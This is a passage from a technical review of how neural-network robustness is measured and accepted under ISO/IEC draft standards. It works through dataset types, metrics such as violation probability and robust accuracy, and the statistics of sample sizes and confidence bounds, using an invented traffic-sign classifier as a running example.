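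Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 photographs from car cameras and had three AI models judge the realism of the results. The models accepted 95% of the images from the best generative AI editor and 26% from the better of two conventional programs. No humans checked these verdicts. The conventional programs did best on fog, with acceptance above 60%, and poorly on snow. Agnihotri and colleagues found the opposite order for predicting failure, with snow ahead of fog. The two studies used different tools, but together they suggest that images that look more realistic don't necessarily predict failures better.

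Generative editors can also alter the content of a scene, which is a problem for signs. This was the sole reason for two-thirds of the judges' rejections of images from the best editor. If an editor adds fog but also turns an 80 into a 60, the image's label is wrong, and a classifier that correctly reads 60 would be marked as failing.

Synthetic tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested perturbations from a simulation on a physical robot. About 95% of those that caused failure in the simulation also did so in reality, and the failures occurred in a broadly similar order (the correlation between failure times was 0.617). The paper recommends using simulation to choose what to test, then running physical tests where safety depends on the result. The sign classifier's developer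 could likewise use synthetic fog to find which signs need photographing in real fog. If all the evidence is synthetic, the claim should specify the program that generated the fog and its settings, not just "fog".

### Three kinds of dataset

ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes three types of dataset for these tests:

- A common dataset represents the domain, and the testers usually apply the perturbations themselves. An example is 5,000 clear photographs of signs to which a program adds fog.
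- Instance-level contrastive data consists of pairs that differ only in the perturbation, such as the same sign photographed from the same spot on a clear day and a foggy one.
- Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and source. An example is clear photographs from one fleet of cars and foggy photographs from another.

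Separate collections are the easiest to gather in the real world, but they can give misleading results. Suppose a classifier misreads 2% of signs in towns and 6% in the country, and fog has no effect on it. If half of the clear photographs and 80% of the foggy ones come from the country, and the rest from towns, it misreads 4% of the clear photographs and 5.2% of the foggy ones. Fog then seems to have lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. ISO/IEC's draft therefore requires the perturbation to be the main difference between the two collections.

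Pairs avoid this problem and also give more precise results from the same number of images. They are hard to obtain outdoors because the lighting and the scene change before the fog arrives. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) could measure only absolute performance on naturally corrupted images because those images had no clean counterparts. Adding fog with software gives perfect pairs but again raises the question of whether the fog is realistic. A compromise is to display or print images and photograph them again under controlled conditions, although *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) warns that rephotographing may itself introduce changes.

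### Counting the conditions

Suppose the developer of the invented sign classifier extends the claim to five perturbations (rotation, fog, motion blur, lens dirt and dim daylight) and tests each at four levels. Testing them one at a time takes 5 × 4 = 20 conditions. Five perturbations form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 pairwise conditions. Testing every combination of one to five perturbations would take 3,124 conditions.

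To check the threshold separately in each of the 180 single and pairwise conditions, with 5,000 images each, the testers would need 900,000 images. A program can make these from 5,000 clear photographs. With real photographs, the testers would have to wait for each condition to occur, such as thick fog on a day when the lens is slightly dirty, so they could realistically cover only a few.

ISO/IEC's draft requires tests of "meaningful" combinations only, so testers can omit some. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* increases the severity of both perturbations in a pair together, from light rain on a nearly clean lens to a downpour on a filthy one. This would reduce the 160 pairwise conditions to 40, but would leave out thick fog with a slightly dirty lens. Dropping perturbations that seem to duplicate each other may remove few tests. *CrowdCC* (2026) compared 23 corruptions on networks that count people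 in crowds, and only one of the 253 pairs ranked the networks almost identically, with a correlation above 0.90. Testers can also leave out combinations in which even a person could not read the sign, provided that the domain excludes them too. Even testing all 160 pairs might not have revealed the mistaken brake light, because that error required heavy rain, droplets on the lens and another vehicle's lights together.

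## What exactly is measured?

After listing the conditions, assessors choose a property to test and then a measure of it. The property is the behaviour they want from the network, such as giving a sign the same label in fog. The measure is a number for how far the network has that property, such as the share of signs whose label changes in fog. The choice of measure matters because two measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

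### Four properties

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. Local robustness is a stability property that requires the same label for every altered image in a neighbourhood. Stability suits decisions with one right answer, such as reading a rotated sign. In the 2023 standard, ISO/IEC advise against using it for chaotic systems, except to compare networks. They allow two kinds of question about stability. With fog, for example, an assessor can ask whether the label stays the same up to density D, or up to what density it stays the same.

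Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It suits networks that output a quantity. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a sign. Camera noise will always shift the estimate slightly, so it would be pointless to require an unchanged output, but the developer can require that the estimate never shifts by more than one metre. Wang and colleagues give a general form of this requirement:

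‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies |*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)| ≤ τ,

where *h* is the network's output, ε limits the change in the input and τ limits the change in the output.

In a note to the 2023 standard, ISO/IEC describe a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This contradicts their definition, which says that a more sensitive network's output varies more. Read literally, the note would make a sign classifier highly sensitive if it ignored the difference between speed limits of 50 and 80. The wording is probably an editing mistake, since an earlier draft (ISO/IEC, 2022) explained sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative", which fits the definition. A contract should therefore state how much the output may change rather than just ask for "high" or "low" sensitivity.

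ISO/IEC define relevance as the ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output. For an image, a program can estimate how much each pixel contributed and show this as a heat map, but a person has to decide whether the ranking is acceptable. Measuring relevance is useful when a network may be right for the wrong reason, like the X-ray classifier that relied on hooks at the edges of the images.

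These judgements generalise poorly. ISO/IEC point out in the draft third part that each analysis is valid for only one input, and that explanations can vary widely between inputs when there are many dimensions. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to rank. A reviewer might approve 20 heat maps that highlight the digits on a sign, but the network might rely on the pole in the 21st image. The interpretation is also subjective. A reviewer who expects the network to look at the digits may accept a vague bright patch over the whole sign, and applying that verdict to thousands of other images would carry over the reviewer's bias.

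Reachability applies when the network controls a system, so that its output affects its next input. If *q*ₜ is the system's state at step *t*, *f*(*q*ₜ) is the network's command and *g* describes how the surroundings respond, then

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*q*ₜ, *f*(*q*ₜ)),

and the usual requirement is that no permitted starting state ever leads to a forbidden one. The invented sign classifier only displays a number, so reachability does not apply to it. If it set the car's speed, an assessor could ask whether the car can ever reach 80 in a 50 zone. One misread image would barely change the speed, but a long run of them might, so the test inputs must form coherent sequences.

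The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that chooses between five steering commands to keep an unmanned aircraft from colliding with another. Ten commands in a row can form 5^10, or almost 9.8 million, sequences. In the draft, ISO/IEC therefore recommend statistical tests of reachability only if the output has few enough dimensions and the testers can try enough sequences.

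### Counting failures on test inputs

The simplest measure, which the Confiance.ai process uses, is the performance drop, or normal performance minus performance under the perturbation. The tester needs labelled data for both conditions but doesn't need a formula for the perturbation. ISO/IEC consider this measure especially useful for out-of-domain inputs, such as Austrian German in the earlier speech example.

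If the tester can produce the perturbation, an alternative is to test in pairs. The tester takes an input *x*ᵢ, applies a change *g* that should not affect the answer, and counts how often the answer changes anyway. Over *N* inputs, the failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[argmax *f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)) ≠ argmax *f*(*x*ᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Nobody has to label the inputs, because the network's first answer serves as the reference. ISO/IEC's examples involve text. A tester can swap neighbouring characters to imitate typos, or add a random web address to a social media post, and check whether the output changes. Pairs can also test sensitivity. If the tester adds a positive phrase to a text, the network's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

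Suppose the sign classifier reads 980 of 1,000 signs correctly in clear air. In fog, it misreads 30 of those 980. Of the 20 signs it had misread, it now reads 10 correctly and gives the other 10 the same wrong label as before. Its accuracy therefore falls from 98% to 96%, a performance drop of two percentage points. The failure rate on pairs is 4%, because the label changed for 40 of the 1,000 signs.

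The performance drop understates the effect of fog because the 10 corrections offset some of the 30 new mistakes. The failure rate counts the corrections as failures and the 10 repeated mistakes as passes. A tester who has labels can avoid both problems by reporting new mistakes, corrections and repeated mistakes separately.

### How close is the nearest failure?

Both of these measures depend on the particular inputs that the tester tried. Other measures concern every possible change up to a given size. One is the smallest perturbation that changes the output, which Wang and colleagues call pointwise robustness:

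ρ(*x*) = inf {ε ≥ 0 : some *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε gets a different label from *x*}.

Here "inf" means, in effect, the smallest value in the set. The calculation needs the network, an image and a way of measuring distance, but not the correct label. Webb and colleagues object that this number gives little information about how common failures are. If ρ is 0.01, a single image near that distance may fail, or half of all the images slightly further away may fail.

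Robust accuracy fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and gives the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change up to that size:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[argmax *f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ ε],

where *y*ᵢ is the correct label, so this measure needs labelled images. In practice, testers often estimate it by attacking each image and counting those for which the attack fails, which can give too high a figure if the attack is weak. ISO/IEC's draft uses the opposite number, the share of images that the network misclassifies.

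Robust accuracy can depend heavily on ε, the maximum size of change allowed in the test. If the smallest change that caused a misclassification were 0.031 for every image in a test set, robust accuracy would be 100% at ε = 0.03 and 0% at ε = 0.032. Robust accuracy also counts an image as a failure whether the model mislabels one altered version or nearly all of them.

Engineers can also calculate a safe distance from how steeply the network's output can change. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it as

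*L* = sup ‖*h*(*x*₂) − *h*(*x*₁)‖ / ‖*x*₂ − *x*₁‖,

where "sup" means, in effect, the largest value over all pairs of different inputs. If *h* is the margin, the network is certain to keep its label under any change smaller than

*r* = margin / *L*.

Suppose an image of a 50 sign scores 6.0 for "50", 4.0 for "80" and less for every other limit. The margin is 2.0. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 8, a change of size 0.1 can reduce it by at most 0.8. Reducing it to zero takes a change of at least 2.0 / 8 = 0.25, so no smaller change can alter the label.

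The constant must apply to the margin itself. If 8 only limits how fast each score can change separately, the score for "50" could fall while the score for "80" rises just as fast. The margin could then shrink at a rate of 16, and the guaranteed radius would be only 0.125.

The network's label for an image may hold beyond a guaranteed radius of 0.25. The radius is calculated from the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere, and the slope near a particular image may be much gentler. If the slope never exceeded 2 within a distance of 1.0 from this image, the label would hold for any change smaller than 1.0. A small guaranteed radius can therefore result from either a fragile network or a pessimistic calculation.

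### How common are the failures?

Webb and colleagues proposed a measure of how common failures are. The violation probability is

*I* = *P*(*s*(*X*) ≥ 0), with *X* drawn from *p*,

which they also write as an integral, the total probability of all the failing inputs. It requires three things:

- the trained network;
- a property function *s*, which is zero or more when an input violates the property;
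- an input model *p*, which says how likely each input is.

For a classifier that should keep the label *c*, *s* is the highest score of any other class minus the score of *c*. For the unaltered 50 sign, *s* = 4.0 − 6.0 = −2.0, so there is no violation. The input model could be uniform noise of up to ε in each pixel, or a distribution of fog densities.

Estimating the probability by drawing many inputs and counting the violations is slow when violations are rare. At a probability of 3 in 10 million, a tester would need over three million draws on average to see one. Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks the search into easier steps. The program draws, say, 10,000 altered images and keeps the 1,000 with the highest values of *s*, those closest to failing. It copies these to get back to 10,000 and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting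 changes that take it back below the cut-off. It then keeps the top tenth of the new set, and repeats the process until the cut-off reaches zero. If the program selects the top tenth six times and 30% of the final set are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

One test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. The method found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Direct sampling missed eight of the 172 even with 10 billion draws, and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for the method. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the method's estimates matched direct sampling where failures were common enough to compare, but nobody could check its estimates for the rarest failures. If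 the method finds no violation, that is only statistical evidence that none exists, because the method stops once its estimate of the probability of a violation falls below a preset minimum.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also argue that practical networks are unlikely to meet worst-case requirements. Since inputs in ordinary use do not come from an adversary, their definition requires only that a network be robust with at least a stated probability. Their algorithm first computes a region that includes all the failing inputs, and perhaps others. It then samples mainly from that region and corrects for the resulting bias, a technique called importance sampling. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of input dimensions, a serious drawback for images.

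Definitions of the violation probability also differ in what they count as a failure. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) compares each answer with the network's answer for the unaltered image, so a sign misread the same way before and after alteration counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues compare each answer with the correct label and average only over images that the network classifies correctly before they are altered.

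The result also depends on the assumed input distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary network on small photographs with noise of nominal size 0.1. Of the photographs it had labelled correctly, 61.65% kept their label under uniform noise, but only 44.2% did under Gaussian noise. Neither distribution models fog. A developer who reports a violation probability must therefore state the distribution and justify it.

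ISO/IEC's draft also lists measures of the network's uncertainty, such as the Shannon entropy of its predicted probabilities,

*H* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ.

Low entropy means high confidence, which the draft treats as evidence of robustness. But a classifier that gives "80" a probability of 99% and "50" the remaining 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, even if the traffic sign shows 50. Entropy therefore cannot replace a count of failures.

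### When two measures rank networks differently

Suppose two invented networks, A and B, correctly label the same 1,000 unaltered images, and testers consider all changes up to a certain size. Network A has failing regions around 600 of the images, each taking up one millionth of the neighbourhood. Network B has them around only 100 images, but each takes up a tenth. If every change in a neighbourhood is equally likely, the results are as follows:

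| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robust accuracy | 40% | 90% |
| Mean violation probability | 0.0000006 | 0.01 |
| Expected failures in a million random trials | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| Share of images with a violation probability of at most 1% | 100% | 90% |

The violation probability is 600 × 0.000001 / 1,000 for A and 100 × 0.1 / 1,000 for B. B has much higher robust accuracy than A, but it fails almost 17,000 times as often under random disturbance.

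For random disturbance, such as sensor noise, the violation probability is the better measure, because noise almost never hits A's small failing regions. For an effective attacker, Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more. Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size is also useful in this case, because an attacker who can calculate where the failing regions are can fool A on 600 images and B on only 100, however small those regions are.

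An attacker who can only guess is closer to the random case. With 1,000 random changes per image, this attacker would almost certainly find a failure for all 100 of B's vulnerable images, but on average for fewer than one of A's 600. Assessors therefore need to specify what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker can make. If a product faces both noise and attacks, they should report both measures.

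The mean violation probability also doesn't show how failures are distributed. B never fails on 900 images and fails 10% of the time on the rest, but its mean would also be 0.01 if it failed 1% of the time on every image. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of images whose violation probability is within a tolerance. A has the larger share at a tolerance of 1%, but at a tolerance of one in 10 million, its share falls to 40% while B's remains 90%.

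The two measures can also give very different results for real networks. Zhang and colleagues compared networks of the same design on the small photographs, including one with ordinary training and one trained on adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, a strong attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 0.0% and the adversarially trained network's was 46.34%. Under uniform noise of up to 0.03, the ordinary network kept its label on 97.64% of the images it had initially labelled correctly, and the adversarially trained network did so on 99.63%.

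Adversarial training looks better on both measures, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%. Multiplying each network's two percentages gives the share of all images that it labels correctly both before and after the noise. With weak noise, this share is about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so the ordinary network would be better for a user who faces nothing stronger. With noise of up to 0.12, the shares are about 44.6% and 79.5%, so the adversarially trained network is clearly better.

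The same results include a small reversal like the one between A and B. The training method TRADES scored 48.99% under attack and 94.55% under noise of up to 0.12. AT-PR, which trains the network on adversarial examples from the largest failing regions it can find, scored lower under attack (44.01%) but higher under noise (95.46%). The difference under noise is small enough that it might not recur with another training run.

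### Measures that can only compare networks

ISO/IEC's draft includes two kinds of measure that assessors should use to compare networks, but not to assess one network in absolute terms. The first kind, separability metrics, estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the draft's example, a program uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the Lipschitz constant (the steepest slope) near an image.

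ISO/IEC do not explain the restriction, but the likely reason is that the program can underestimate the slope. Suppose the estimate is 8, but the true constant is 20. With a margin of 2.0, the program reports a radius of 0.25, although the true constant guarantees only 0.1. A change of 0.15 might then alter the label despite being within the reported radius. Webb and colleagues note that, in practice, one earlier estimate of this type was often larger than a change already known to alter the label, so it could not have been a lower bound.

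Such estimates can still rank two networks correctly if their errors are similar. But a network with steep slopes in very narrow places could appear more robust than one with gentler slopes throughout, so even a comparison should be checked against another measure. The networks must also perform the same task on the same domain, as ISO/IEC require for comparisons based on stability.

The second kind measures curvature. It relies on the manifold assumption that realistic inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full input space. A program measures how sharply the corresponding surface of outputs bends, and a simpler surface suggests a more robust network. A curvature value doesn't convert into a failure rate or a safe perturbation size, so a developer couldn't use it to show that a sign classifier fails on at most 1 in 1,000 images, but it could help them choose which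 of several trained versions to assess first.

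## How are acceptance criteria set and applied?

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before the assessment, for deciding whether a measured result passes or fails. It needs a threshold, such as 1 failure in 1,000 images, and a way to allow for chance in the test. In the draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC tell organisations to base the threshold on the task, the domain, the context of use, existing knowledge and good practice, and to justify it in writing. They do not explain how to turn these into a number, but engineers in aviation, rail and robotics have several ways of doing so.

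### From an accident to a failure rate

The most direct way to set acceptance criteria is to start from the harm the whole system could cause and work back to the network. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. They begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to the system's data flows and ask what each deviation could lead to. For example, a wrong value from the object detector could bring the robot too close to a cable.

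The engineers then draw a fault tree, in which an AND gate joins failures that must happen together and an OR gate joins failures that are each enough alone. They set a maximum tolerable probability for the accident and try different component failure rates until the accident's calculated probability is within that limit.

Suppose the maker of the car with the invented sign classifier decides that the car may display a wrong limit for at most 1 sign in a million. A car that passes 20,000 signs a year would then display one wrong limit every 50 years on average, although a million such cars would display 20,000 a year between them. The car also checks each reading against a digital map, so a wrong limit reaches the display only if the classifier misreads the sign and the map check misses the mistake. At this AND gate,

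P(wrong limit displayed) = P(misreading) × P(map check fails | misreading),

where the last term is the probability that the check fails when the classifier has misread the sign. If the check fails 1 time in 1,000, independently of the classifier, the classifier may misread 1 sign in 1,000. That would justify the threshold in the earlier claim, which was only a placeholder.

The classifier and the map can both be wrong at the same roadworks, because temporary signs are often dirty or tilted and the map may still hold the old limit. The map could be wrong for only 1 in 1,000 signs overall but for 5% of the signs that the classifier misreads. The classifier's allowed error rate then falls to 0.000001 / 0.05, or 2 in 100,000. A classifier that misread 1 sign in 1,000 would cause 50 wrong displays per million signs instead of one. The developer therefore needs to find out how often the map is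 wrong at the signs the classifier misreads, which can't be worked out from the map's overall error rate.

A derivation for aviation relies even more heavily on independence. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets requirements for a network that detects No Entry signs at airports so that a system can warn the pilots. The target is to miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the system misses it with probability

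P(*M* ≥ 7) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where *M* is the number of images with a miss and C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result stays within the target up to a *p* of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. The network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image would then make the system miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai considers the independence assumption acceptable for setting requirements, provided that engineers verify the system on realistic, correlated images. This is safe only if they test the system directly against the target of 2 missed signs in 10,000, because a network can meet the requirement for single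 images while the system misses far too many signs.

### Where the target for the whole system comes from

A fault tree can divide up a target, but somebody still has to choose it. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators already use for other technology:

- Under the French railway principle "globally at least equivalent", a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
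- Under "substantial equivalence", the maker of a new medical device in the United States must show that it is equivalent to one already on the market.
- Under "minimum endogenous mortality", a new system should not significantly increase the risk to the group of people with the lowest natural death rate.
- Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", the developer must keep reducing the remaining risk until the cost and effort of going further are unreasonable.

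The British principle doesn't set a threshold by itself, and it can require more than a threshold does. Suppose the sign classifier already passes because it misreads fewer than 1 sign in 1,000, but a cheap heater that keeps the lens clear would halve its misreadings. Under the principle, the developer should still fit the heater.

If an organisation has no target when a project starts, ISO/IEC's draft requires it to set a threshold during development, considering a measured baseline. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, likewise uses performance under standard conditions as the baseline for defining tolerable deviations. A baseline is useful for noticing when a later version gets worse, but it shows what the network can do, which may be less than its use requires.

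### Human performance as the benchmark

Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising source of targets for many systems, but they found little data on the divers and remote operators their robot would replace. Railways have somewhat more data. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU Regulation 402/2013 offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, and estimating the risk explicitly. They argue that a human driver can count as the similar system when a computer takes over watching the track.

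That benchmark may be so low that a computer could match the drivers and still fail to prevent most collisions. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in one European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions.

Tagiew and Balaji also present 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube on or near the track, and the researchers recorded their reaction times. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary shift. The published data leave out how many cubes the drivers missed. An assessor could use these measurements to set a limit on reaction time, but not on the rate of missed obstacles.

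Human performance can also determine which perturbations a network should withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They measured each change with an image-quality formula, on a scale from 0 (no loss of visual information) to 1 (complete loss). About 2,000 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each of eight transformations, such as frost and blur, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

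Hu and colleagues set each limit at the amount of change where human performance starts to fall by a statistically significant amount. For frost, people stayed as accurate as on the original images up to 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. On a second set of photographs with much lower resolution, both frost limits were 0.61. The limits therefore do not transfer between kinds of image, and the sign classifier would need its own experiment. For brightness, Hu and colleagues give limits of 0.80 and 0.86 in their text but 0.87 for both in their table, so anyone using those values should recalculate them from the data.

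Statistical significance is a questionable way to set the limits, because it depends on the size of the experiment. With more participants, smaller drops become significant, so people seem to tolerate less. A fixed drop, such as two percentage points, would avoid this. The limits may also be too lenient for a sign classifier, because a driver usually has several seconds to read a sign and could probably cope with more frost than a participant who sees it for a fifth of a second.

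None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison with 7,718 people, 14 kinds of corruption and 16 categories of object. They compared performance over the whole range from an intact image to an unrecognisable one, using the index

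1 − (network's average shortfall) / (average human performance).

If people are right 80% of the time on average over the range, and the network's shortfall averages 10 percentage points, the index is 1 − 10/80 = 0.875. The shortfall counts as zero wherever the network does better than people, so excelling in light blur can't offset failures in heavy blur. No network matched people over the whole range.

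These experiments show which images a network should be able to classify correctly, but not how often it can be allowed to fail on them. The sign classifier's developer could use them to choose the fog density D in the claim, but would still need a hazard analysis to set the failure limit of 1 in 1,000.

### How many trials are enough?

Once the threshold is fixed, the testers can calculate how many trials they need. The simplest plan allows no failures. A classifier with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05 when *p* is at the threshold, so

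*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. For 2 in 100,000, which applies if roadworks defeat the map check, they need about 150,000. Testing on independently chosen signs is feasible for the higher threshold but would be a large project for the lower one, so it might be cheaper to improve the map at roadworks.

A plan with no failures allowed is also hard on good classifiers. One that fails on 1 image in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing some failures improves its chances but takes more trials:

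| Failures allowed | Trials for 1 in 1,000 | Trials for 2 in 100,000 | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | about 150,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 237,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | about 315,000 | 39% |

The testers must choose a row before they start, because extending or repeating a failed test gives a bad classifier another chance to pass.

Pai uses a different calculation for the runway signs, where the aim is to estimate a miss rate of about 10% accurately. For an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, a general bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives

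*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the bound requires 26,393 independent images. It is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. Pai points out that a normal approximation can reduce the number. For a miss rate of 10%, it would be about 6,800.

All these calculations assume independent trials, and test images are often related. Suppose the sign classifier's testers photograph 300 signs and have a program make 10 altered copies of each, with different fog and rotation. They now have 3,000 images, apparently enough for the threshold of 1 in 1,000. But a sign with worn digits may be hard to read in all 10 copies. If the correlation between the results for two copies of the same photograph is 0.5, then when one copy fails, any other copy of it also fails about half the time. The standard correction for *N* images in groups of *m* with correlation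 ρ is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545.

Even if the classifier reads all 3,000 images correctly, this result only rules out failure rates above roughly 5.5 in 1,000. Making more copies hardly helps, because at this correlation 300 photographs count as at most 600 independent trials. With 10 copies of each, the testers would need about 1,650 photographs. The correction is approximate when failures are rare, and the testers must estimate the correlation from data, which is hard if they see few failures, so the cautious choice is to count each photograph as one trial.

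### The draft's rule ignores chance

Many assessments measure a drop in performance instead of a failure rate. According to ISO/IEC's draft, the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured drop is below the threshold. The draft has similar rules for failure rates and violation probabilities, and none of them allows for sampling error. A network whose true drop is just over the threshold would therefore pass almost half the time. The earlier result of 4 failures in 5,000 images would also pass, although it does not support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

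Suppose the limit on the drop in accuracy is three percentage points. An early version of the sign classifier, tested on 4,000 images in each condition, is right 98.0% of the time in clear air and 95.6% of the time in fog. The measured drop is 2.4 points, so the classifier passes under the draft's rule. Whether the evidence supports a pass depends on how the testers collected the images.

If they used the same 4,000 signs in both conditions, they can count the individual changes. The classifier misread 120 signs in fog that it had read correctly in clear air, and it correctly read 24 that it had misread. With *b* = 120, *c* = 24 and *n* = 4,000,

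drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 2.4 points,

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* ≈ 0.298 points.

The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary between samples. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the result gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.89 points. This is below three, so the classifier passes.

If the testers used two independent sets of 4,000 signs, the standard error is

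√(0.980 × 0.020 / 4,000 + 0.956 × 0.044 / 4,000) ≈ 0.393 points.

The upper bound is now 3.05 points, and the classifier fails. Pairs give a more precise result because a hard sign is hard in both conditions, which cancels out much of the variation between signs. A smaller test would raise the upper bound. With 500 pairs, of which the classifier lost 15 and gained 3, the drop would again be 2.4 points but the upper bound would be 3.78. All three results pass under the draft's rule.

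The draft mentions confidence intervals, but as a way to describe how performance varies between retrained networks. An easy way to repair the rule would be to require the upper confidence bound, not just the measured value, to be below the threshold.

Hu and colleagues already use an upper bound of this kind. For ResNet50, a widely used network, they measured a drop in accuracy of 0.45 points under added noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper bound is about 1.45 points, and the network fails because they allow no drop. This is too strict, because even if noise had no effect on a network's accuracy, the upper bound would still be above zero in about 95% of tests. Some of the networks they tested gave slightly more consistent answers than required and still failed. A rule with both a small tolerance and a confidence bound would avoid both this problem and the draft's.

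Testers must also keep the network's settings the same in every condition. *AegisBench*, a test of networks that detect people in aerial search-and-rescue images, sets each detector's confidence cut-off once, on clean data, and keeps it for all 28 conditions (*AegisBench*, 2026). A rescue team has to commit to one cut-off before a mission, so retuning it for each kind of bad weather would make the detector look more robust than it would be in use.

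### Why a limit on the drop needs a floor

The early version of the classifier meets the three-point limit with paired data, but it misreads 44 of every 1,000 foggy signs, and the claim allows only one.

A limit on the drop can also fail a model that has improved. Suppose the developer retrains the early version and raises its accuracy from 98.0% to 99.5% in clear air and from 95.6% to 96.0% in fog. It is now more accurate in both conditions, but it fails because the drop has grown from 2.4 to 3.5 points. The developer could get it to pass by reducing its accuracy in clear air.

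The criterion therefore needs to set a minimum performance under the perturbation itself. One way to do this is to write robustness requirements as performance requirements (*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, 2025) that must hold over a stated range of conditions. The limit on the drop is still useful as a warning, because a large drop at density D suggests that the classifier may fail badly in slightly thicker fog.

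The accuracy floor has to suit the use. *SynDORBench*, a test of AI models that look for people in poor visibility, treats accuracy below 80% (*SynDORBench*, 2026) as operationally unreliable, based on studies of how people are detected in practice. The same floor would let the sign classifier misread 200 signs in 1,000. The floor also needs a confidence bound. At 95% confidence, an accuracy of 95.6% on 4,000 independent images supports a floor of 95% but not 95.5%.

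Requiring a network to pass several criteria does not increase the risk of accepting a bad network, because a network that violates a criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing it. But it makes a good network more likely to fail. ISO/IEC's draft requires a separate check against the threshold in each part of the domain. If a good classifier had a 95% chance of passing in each of the 180 single and pairwise conditions counted earlier, and the results were independent, it would pass all of them about once in 10,000 assessments. The testers would need far more images per condition or fewer conditions, and should settle which in the protocol.

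## What can tests, attacks and proofs each establish?

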